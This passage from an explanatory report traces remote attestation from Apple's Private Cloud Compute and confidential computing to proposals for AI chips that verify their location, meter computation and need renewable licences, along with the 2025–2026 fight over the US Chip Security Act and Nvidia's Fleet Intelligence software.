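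Users must also prove that they are legitimate, so that Apple can keep strangers off its servers. Mozilla notes that Apple uses unlinkable tokens for this, so the server can confirm that a request comes from a legitimate user without identifying which one.

The messaging app Signal began using SGX in 2017 to find which of a user's contacts were on Signal without being able to read the address book. In 2025 Meta announced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, Google announced its own in November, and Anthropic published research on running its models this way. OpenAI had called in 2024 for AI chips that would keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, encrypted until an approved chip loaded them. This would protect the company's property as well as the customer's data.

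Customers still have to trust somebody. The Trusted Computing Group thinks they are safer when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two would have to collude to cheat. Apple is both, and it also makes the phone that checks the log. The consortium adds that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, and that a malicious operator can still learn something from side effects, such as a protected program's timing.

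Operators also have physical access to the machines. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, placed between the processor and its memory, to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. Schoen's 2002 notes on Palladium had mentioned a very similar attack on a PC's memory. Intel and AMD replied to TEE.fail that their designs did not cover physical attacks. A customer of a large cloud company may accept that risk, since the company's staff would have a lot to lose by attacking the machines, but an attestation from an unknown operator's server gives much less assurance.

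### Why the two kinds of proof fared differently

| Case | Who proves what to whom | Reach | Main objection | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity | Phone to app maker | About 9% of the most downloaded apps | Excludes secure systems that Google hasn't certified | In use, with a few banks making exceptions |
| Anti-cheat checks | PC to game company | Several of the largest PC games | Shuts out Linux players, intrusive software | In use and spreading |
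| Web Environment Integrity | Browser to website | None | Websites could dictate the browser | Withdrawn |
| Private Access Tokens | Apple device to website | Apple devices since 2022 | Favours approved hardware | In use, with little protest |
| Confidential computing | Cloud server to customer | All the large cloud companies | Leaks and physical attacks | In use |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's server to iPhone | iPhones with Apple's AI features | Apple controls every part | In use, and copied |

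Critics of server attestation mostly say that it proves too little, whereas critics of device attestation say that it gives the other side too much power. This is probably because device attestation requires users' devices to prove themselves to someone else, but it is less contentious when the device's owner chooses the verifier. Companies check their employees' laptops without much controversy. EFF opposed attestation on the web but accepted that human rights workers might send attestations to a technologist they trust, to find out whether a government has infected their phones.

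The customers' expertise explains less. Companies that rent servers can hire people to read a technical report, and ordinary phone users can't. But Signal and Private Cloud Compute also serve ordinary users, who have raised no comparable objection. Expertise matters more for whether the proof works, because most iPhone owners depend on a few researchers to inspect Apple's log.

Device attestation is worse for people who lack alternatives. A company that dislikes confidential computing can rent an ordinary server, while a GrapheneOS user in the United States has almost no other way to pay by phone. But many of the 2026 disputes arose in Europe, where GrapheneOS users have more choice, so people evidently objected to a bank refusing their phone even when they could pay some other way.

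Visibility helps explain which device checks survived. Google published its browser proposal on an open mailing list before any website relied on it, so opponents had time to organise and nobody lost anything when Google dropped it. Play Integrity spread through components that users never see, and Apple introduced its tokens as a convenience. But Apple advertised Private Cloud Compute, making it as visible as any of these, and the publicity did it no harm.

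Which party must attest to the other probably matters most, because it determines who bears the loss when a check wrongly refuses a machine. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can condemn AI hardware worth millions, so cloud operators have a strong reason to get the checks right. If a bank's app wrongly refuses a phone, the customer loses the service and the bank loses at most one customer. GrapheneOS has had to persuade banks one at a time to fix errors that cost the banks almost nothing.

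## Proposals for AI chips that report and limit their use, 2023–2026

Confidential computing lets a customer check the software on a cloud company's server. Since 2023 researchers have proposed similar functions, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that would let a government check where a company's AI chips are and what they are doing.

Chips attract regulators because they are easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could cover them without affecting ordinary computers.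 The developer of a leading model may need more than 100,000 of them working together, which is hard to hide. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got round the rules. Some researchers also hope that states will one day agree to limit AI development and use chips to verify each other's compliance.

### Finding out where a chip is

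The mildest proposal is to work out a chip's location from the time it takes to reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and notes the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second and has to cover the distance twice, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

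If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 4,000 km, so the chip is at most 2,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

Since the reply time gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance from a landmark, the check can show that the chip is in a permitted area but not that it is in a forbidden one. Suppose a company may keep its chips in Singapore but not in China. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km and can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China, although the chip may be in Singapore behind a congested network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the chip is in a forbidden area. That would catch smugglers, but an honest owner with a poor connection would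 have to prove the chip's location some other way. More landmarks and repeated measurements would make such cases rarer.

An owner could fake a chip's location by speeding up its replies. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, so a chip with a radio link could in principle reply within 20 milliseconds from 3,000 km away. An owner could also extract the chip's private key and load it into a device near the landmark, so that the device answers for a chip anywhere in the world. Like all attestation, the scheme works only if the owner cannot extract the key.

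In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose using delay checks to help officials enforce export controls, because documents and visits can mislead them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Such replicas would fail a delay check because they can't sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks as highly effective and not invasive, and think they could start within about a year. The checks would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

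*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is less optimistic, holding that location verification doesn't exist on current hardware and can't be added to chips that lack certain firmware. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because newer Nvidia data-centre chips have signing hardware that a software update could use, while many older chips without it will stay in service. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts the software version of location verification among those that need engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The estimate is by Brass and Aarne, who worked out the idea for AI chips.

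Delay checks rarely reveal more than the country a chip is in, which gives owners some privacy. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest ways to increase that privacy. The chip could measure its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then release only a signed statement that it is in a permitted area. The Chip Security Act has since brought location verification before Congress.

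### Measuring what a chip computes

Some AI rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. Ansari points out that regulators have had to rely on developers' self-reported figures.

An ordinary quote can't confirm those figures, because it identifies the software but not how much work it did. AI chips already contain counters that measure this work, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. They propose meters that users can't reset, with a protected key to sign the readings.

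A chip counts only its own operations, but training a large model takes thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues would have each chip attach a signed "receipt" to its results, which the next chip adds to its own. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3, 4 and 2 × 10^24 operations to a model. The total is 9 × 10^24, and the last chip can certify to the regulator that the model is below the European threshold without revealing the exact total, the data or the model's design.

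A developer could still hide a training run by withholding its receipts, so the regulator could ask the developer to account for everything its chips did. If a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, it can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, enough to train a model above the European threshold. If receipts show that 2.5 × 10^25 of these were used for other work, the remaining 10^24 or so are too few for such a run that month. This works only if the regulator knows about all the developer's chips, so the regulator also needs a register of who owns them.

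Observers could also recognise training from outside, by patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested them systematically against people who disguise their work. Developers might also spread a training run over many sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents, though it isn't clear that this method can keep up with the largest models. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken checks on total computation more than it weakens location checks or licences.

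Even a perfect record wouldn't reveal a user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that a model searching software for security holes performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

O'Gara and colleagues want chips to release data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. As Schoen had argued about PCs, consent means less if owners must give it to keep their chips. Ansari thinks secure meters and detailed workload reports both still need research. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's confidential computing didn't yet cover work shared among several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Without that coverage, chips can't attest to the training of a leading model.

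### Licences that run out

In January 2024 two research organisations proposed that AI chips should need a renewable permission to work. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called this an operating licence. The RAND Corporation called its version "offline licensing".

O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into three parts:

- The licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature with a key it stores permanently. The licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on another, and carries a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice.
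- A meter counts the work done, for example in clock cycles.
- A throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip drops to 1% of its computing performance.

Intel already sells something similar, a service that charges customers to unlock functions on chips they have bought.

The owner of a smuggled chip controls what reaches it and could block a remote stop command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chip stops unless somebody renews its permission. With this design, a failure in the renewal system would also stop chips whose owners have broken no rule, for example if the issuer loses its signing key or goes out of business.

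CNAS presented licences as an alternative to broader export bans. If officials could cut off chips that reached the wrong buyer, they wouldn't need to restrict sales to whole countries. If each licence covers 30 days of work, a chip stolen at a random moment will run for another 15 days on average. Shorter licences would reduce that time, but owners would depend on the issuer more often.

CNAS assured owners that the scheme would need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, and proposed applying it mainly to data-centre chips. It also argued that the technology was familiar, since iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google checks the chips in its own data centres, and online games use TPMs against cheats.

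These precedents are weaker than CNAS suggests, because none of them stops a whole device. The module in CNAS's design would block an AI chip with outdated firmware or an expired licence, which is close to what Anderson had wrongly feared from the TPM. CNAS would also use licences to enforce legally required verification, so owners who refused to report on their chips could lose the use of them.

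CNAS thought that a firmware update could deliver an early version to exported chips, and that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. It conceded that commercial chip security isn't usually designed to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. As an intermediate step, it suggested chips designed to show signs of tampering, backed by occasional inspections. Ansari estimates that it would take about four years after development for enough of the new chips to come into use.

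### Off-switches and programmable rules

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a licence check that would be much harder to remove. Each chip would have thousands of small "security blocks" scattered among its ordinary circuits instead of a single security module. Each block controls something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition logic. It generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and then allows a set amount of work. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

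The design exists only on paper, and Petrie leaves open who should decide when to withhold a licence. The proposed safeguards mostly protect owners against accidents and theft. Several parties would have to cooperate to use the signing keys, copies of the keys would be kept in several places, and licences would last for days in case the network failed. However, the allowance would return to zero whenever the chip lost power, so a data centre would need new licences after every power cut. The chip would also carry the issuer's public key in its circuits, so nobody could transfer the authority to issue licences after manufacture.

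The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is more ambitious because its rules can change. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which monitors everything that goes in and out. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The processor could produce receipts or enforce rules, such as stopping a large training run unless the model passed safety tests.

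Petrie and colleagues want states to use these devices to reassure each other without revealing their secrets. The enclosures would have to withstand attacks by governments, and the design would be open to inspection. They describe several answers to the question of who may set the rules:

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Nobody; the device only proves claims | Anything, though refusing to prove a claim may have consequences |
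| Binding commitment | The owner, for a fixed period | Nothing outside the commitment until it ends |
| Operating licence | A regulator or other authority | Whatever the licence allows |
| Shared ruleset | A group of states that must approve each change | Anything within the rules, which no single state can change |

How well a shared arrangement protects chip owners depends on its voting rule. Suppose five states hold keys for operating licences. If every licence needs all five signatures, any one state can stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, no state can stop the chips alone, but each can license whatever its own companies want to do. If three are needed, the chips stop only when at least three states refuse.

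Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, a chip with an expired licence would still run in small clusters or do work on an approved list. But it would be hard to make owners install corrections to the baseline, so any loophole in it could last as long as the chip.

The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed that the chips enforce the rules without reporting to anyone. The rules would also limit later rules, so that no government could add a reporting duty. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this probably couldn't work in early versions, because somebody would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, and write firmware that would never need correcting. They thought the best way to achieve the same aim was a device that only verifies and never forces an update.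 Elsewhere in the report, though, they suggest that the processor could block a chip that hasn't installed an update in, say, three months. That would fix security holes, but it would also let whoever approves updates impose new rules on chips people had already bought.

According to one model, states could have good reason to keep an agreement based on these devices. In the model, the agreement holds if other states would notice a violation early enough to limit the violator's chance of winning the race to 75%, if an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if victory is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is about the same as keeping it. A government that thought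 catastrophe less likely would have a reason to break the agreement, and one that could make its own chips could leave the processor out.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chip designers would need one to four years to build the functions in, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing chips or updating their firmware would be quicker, but these measures would be easier to defeat.

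### Kill switches, civil liberties and copy protection

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro attacked the CNAS and RAND proposals soon after they appeared. He argued that foreign buyers, including allies, would fear that the US government could shut down their computers, just as American politicians feared that China might disable vehicles and port cranes in the United States. He also thought that the functions would add costs without benefiting customers, who would turn to other suppliers. He considered RAND's other proposal, to let chips communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of partners, much less controversial. Nvidia later opposed kill switches as well.

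CNAS argued that licences would help American firms sell more, because officials could allow exports that they would otherwise forbid. This is probably true of sales to companies in countries that would otherwise get no chips, but probably not of sales to companies in allied countries, which could already buy chips without conditions and would only lose from a licence. Defenders of trusted computing had the same difficulty with bank accounts that customers could already use without it. The argument for licences is therefore strongest if governments use them only to open closed markets, but nothing in the hardware would limit them to that use.

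Ansari reports that Lennart Heim, a prominent researcher on governing AI through computing power, and two colleagues have also warned that "intrusive compute governance measures risk infringing on civil liberties" and that central control could entrench existing differences in power. O'Gara and colleagues share the concern. They cite the Clipper chip as a reason for strong safeguards, and propose to exempt gaming chips, publish the design of the mechanisms and require several countries to approve any update. But they add that Nvidia could use the mechanisms to stop customers from buying gaming chips in bulk for AI training, which some have done in breach of its terms, much as printer makers blocked refilled cartridges.

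Some of the proposals also resemble DRM. An operating licence fits Microsoft's 2003 definition when a buyer accepts it as a condition of export. But an attacker gains less by breaking the protection on an AI chip than on a film, because a film needs to leak only once, while an unlocked chip does only the work of one chip. Somebody who unlocked 100 chips in a laboratory would have a thousandth of a 100,000-chip cluster. Petrie's design therefore aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A flaw in the firmware or a stolen signing key would be more serious, because it could unlock many chips at once.

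Petrie and colleagues also propose "controlled deployment", where a developer lets foreign data centres run its model but encrypts the weights so that only approved devices can use them. Like a film, the weights can be copied without limit once someone extracts them from a single device.

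## The dispute over tracking AI chips, 2025–2026

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, wanted to put two of these functions into US law. In the spring of 2025 he told Reuters he was planning a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said Nvidia had already built much of the tracking technology into its chips, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

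Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate version the same month. The House bill required tracking but called only for a study of ways to interfere with diverted chips.

### The first version of the bill

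The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It would allow any method that was "feasible and appropriate" by then. Licensed exporters would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could also check locations itself and keep a record of every exported chip and its current user.

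The bill's second stage would have required Commerce to study further functions within a year, including ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within another two years. Exported chips might therefore have needed a workload check or a shutdown function about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law said the second stage could lead to a kill switch, and warned that the required functions could create new vulnerabilities.

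The sponsors were responding to smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers who proposed using delay checks for export control, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

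In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to "explore" using location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern". The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and to first order a review of their technical feasibility. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that some policy experts also feared a tracking requirement would lead to more intrusive controls on chips.

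### Nvidia's answer to Beijing and Washington

At the end of July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a less capable AI chip that the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. The bill wasn't law, but according to Transformer, the American tracking proposals had probably fed the Chinese suspicions.

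In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in hospitals, air traffic systems and data centres. Governments and companies had worked together to remove the risk when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, and Nvidia thought it would be perverse to add a weakness on purpose.

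Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 telephone encryption chip for which the US government kept the keys. Nvidia wrote that the keys had created a central weakness for adversaries to exploit, and that the government's access had undermined users' confidence. The comparison fits a kill switch well, because somebody must hold the power to use it and a thief could steal that power, but it fits a location check poorly, since nobody gains access to the owner's data. Nvidia also mentioned "fundamental flaws" that researchers had found in Clipper. The best-known flaw, found by Blaze, let users shut out the government, which was a problem for the police rather than for the phone's owner.

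Nvidia didn't mention location verification in the post, although the Chinese regulator had asked about tracking as well as shutdown. Transformer attributes the omission to commercial concerns, since overseas customers who distrust American chips may not care much whether a function can stop a chip or only locate it.

Nvidia explained which functions it considered acceptable. Supporters of chip controls had compared them to "find my phone" and remote wipe on smartphones. Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and that its own monitoring tools worked with the user's knowledge and consent. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This argument combined the distinction between software and hardware with the distinction between functions the owner can refuse and those the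 owner can't. Nvidia didn't discuss software that its customers would have to run.

### The supporters' reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It quoted a clause under which the Act may not be construed as requiring functions that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The House bill of May 2025 had no such clause, so the quotation must come from a later version.

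The clause does less than the Action Fund claimed. It prevents Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, which was the main danger in the bill's second stage. But it doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one or Congress from requiring one in another law. It also doesn't cover a workload check, which can report on a chip without hindering it.

The Action Fund preferred checks based on signal delay, which it expected to place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of light in optical fibre, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to sign it. The server that sends the signal would therefore have to be quite close to the data centre. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimated that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a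 year.

The Action Fund also rejected the comparison with Clipper for three reasons. It said that signal checks would need a software update rather than new hardware, that the software couldn't read the data on the chip, and that the process would be public and run by the companies. The second reason is the strongest, because Clipper was designed to let police listen in. The third depends on details of the law. The Action Fund said companies would receive the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But under the first House text, Commerce could also have kept its own record of locations and users.

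The Action Fund added that operators already track each chip's temperature and power use, and that power use can reveal when a company is training a model. It thought confirming that a chip was within 50 miles of a certain place was much less invasive.

### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025 news agencies reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software to check the location of its chips. TRT World describes it as an optional update that customers would install to monitor all their AI chips. The software used the chips' confidential computing functions and estimated their location from the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia called the product Fleet Intelligence. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

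The software met both conditions Nvidia had set in August, since it was neither hardware nor compulsory. It was harder to reconcile with what Nvidia had reportedly said in private. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, in which anonymous former congressional staff members said Nvidia had told them in 2025 that it couldn't locate its chips as the bill required. According to them, the company had said that this would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. Nvidia may have meant a different task, since finding a chip whose owner wants to hide it is much harder than helping an owner keep an inventory.

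In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" were fair at the time. Researchers had shown a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Nvidia didn't make its own tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available until May. "Infeasible" was harder to defend, because Nvidia had confirmed three months earlier that it was building that product. Trade groups had also asked for tests on a global scale before any law required tracking. The Action Fund called this a "Catch-22", because the same groups opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

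It is uncertain how independent of Nvidia the association's objection was. Its board included Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* quotes a former association official who said that Teter came to dominate the group and that people grew frustrated because it was "echoing what Nvidia was saying". The association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history. Nvidia's own spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists rose from four to 34. Most of this lobbying concerned sales to China in general, not the tracking bill alone. Other companies also had reasons to object, because the bill would cover the chips of Nvidia's competitor AMD and could affect American firms that build data centres abroad.

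The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on March 26, a week after the smuggling indictment in the Super Micro case. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0. The bill's sponsors said they had used technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry. Both parties supported the bill, but it still needed floor time in both chambers. The annual defence bill offered another route. The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, a week after the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

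### Three weeks in November

On November 12, 2026, Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, but by then leaders of both parties wanted the Chip Security Act and two other export measures in the defence bill. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, the trade groups still argued that compulsory tracking would reduce American companies' sales and leave more of the market to Chinese competitors.

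On the day Huang resigned, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account is still plausible, because Nvidia's customers were already using software that could show which country a chip was in. His background may also explain why Nvidia gave him a different answer than it gave congressional staff. Some of Semafor's sources said that Nvidia had counted on most aides not knowing enough about the technology to argue.

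The Commerce Department meanwhile issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they couldn't buy. Exporters now needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

On November 30, the day before House committees were due to interview Huang behind closed doors, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let US export officials audit which chips a company had and where they were. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. It also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the hardware was still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia hadn't disclosed how it would enforce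 the requirement or what would happen to a company that refused.

The announcement didn't satisfy the committees. After questioning Huang and Teter, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Huang had said that Teter was responsible, but Teter had denied it.

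On December 4, Eastland reported in Bloomberg that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Her sources said that the negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three export measures. This was a real advance, since in 2025 Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove another export measure from the annual defence bill. But Congress hadn't yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill, though they had passed one every year for half a century.

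### What the Act requires and what it excludes

According to the reports and the Action Fund, the later text allows three ways to check where chips are:

- Somebody inspects the site or takes an inventory there.
- A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, certifies that it has secure control of the chips. This is a statement by the company and not a cryptographic attestation.
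- The chip answers a signal, as in the Action Fund's preferred method.

Inspections and signed certificates exist partly because some data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips can't answer a signal. Both are easier to cheat than the signal check. The men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors replicas, and a certificate is only as reliable as the company that signs it. MIT Technology Review considered the signal check the hardest of the three to evade, and in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that it was also the cheapest.

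Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

| | House bill, May 2025 | Later text, as its supporters and the press describe it | Foster's plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A verification function on every covered chip | Inspection, company certificate or signal check | Not announced |
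| Duty to report | Wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Not announced |
| Workload checks | Commerce studies them and may require them | The kill-switch clause doesn't cover them | Not announced |
| Stopping a diverted chip | Commerce studies it and may require it | Nobody may read the Act as requiring it | The chip needs a valid licence |

The experts who warned in 2025 that tracking would lead to more intrusive controls can cite Foster's plan as evidence. But Foster wanted licences before the tracking bill existed, so the bill didn't give him the idea. The bill may still help his case, because a law requiring companies to locate their chips would also produce a list of chips in the wrong place that the government couldn't switch off.

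### From optional to required

The announcement of November 30 meant that foreign neoclouds could no longer decline to run Nvidia's software, but the software itself had changed very little since its introduction. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads operating data without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the chip is genuine. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that the program has no remote switch.

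This is a partial retreat from the standard Nvidia set in August 2025. The function is still software that customers know about, and anyone can read its code, but it is no longer optional. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would promise to use the software if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules were "vilifying an entire region" and adding work for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

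A neocloud can presumably still remove the program and keep using its chips. Nvidia's power over neoclouds comes from future sales, so the requirement works best on companies that expect to buy again. It does little against the shell companies that Grunewald described, which resell the chips before anyone installs them.

Tracking could still indirectly expose chips that don't report if Nvidia compared the reports with its sales. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 chips and 9,400 report from Malaysia. The other 600 may be broken, in storage or in China, and an auditor would know which ones to ask about. But the comparison needs a complete list of what Nvidia sold, and tracking can't correct errors in that list. Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short.

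A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it remotely, so Nvidia has begun asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies won't use their chips this way, according to World Journal. The software doesn't provide a way to check those assurances.

Political pressure probably explains the timing of the requirement better than technical progress does. Fleet Intelligence had been generally available since May. In early October Nvidia was still calling the diversion of chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with what China already had. Within two months it faced a criminal investigation of a major customer, new licensing rules and a bill that would force it to act anyway. By imposing the requirement itself, Nvidia could choose who had to use the software and avoid a fixed penalty. The Standard thought the step might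 ease some of the lawmakers' concerns.

The optional version made tracking much easier to require, though it didn't cause the demand for tracking, since Congress had the bill seven months before anyone reported on the software. In 2025 Nvidia could tell congressional staff that tracking needed new technology, and few of them could contradict it. A year later it had a free product running on 100,000 chips. Schoen had warned in 2003 that once customers can prove something, they can be required to prove it. In this case Nvidia gave customers the means to prove it and then required them to do so.

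The next extension may be more reporting about a chip's work rather than a kill switch, because reporting would be far easier to add. Foster's licences would need chips that don't run without a licence, which would take new firmware or hardware on Nvidia's chips. Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip from running, but it already sends operating data to Nvidia's servers. If that data includes power use in enough detail, Nvidia could start to look for signs of training without installing anything new on its customers' machines. Nvidia hasn't announced any such plan, and the Act's kill-switch clause wouldn't prevent one.

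## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

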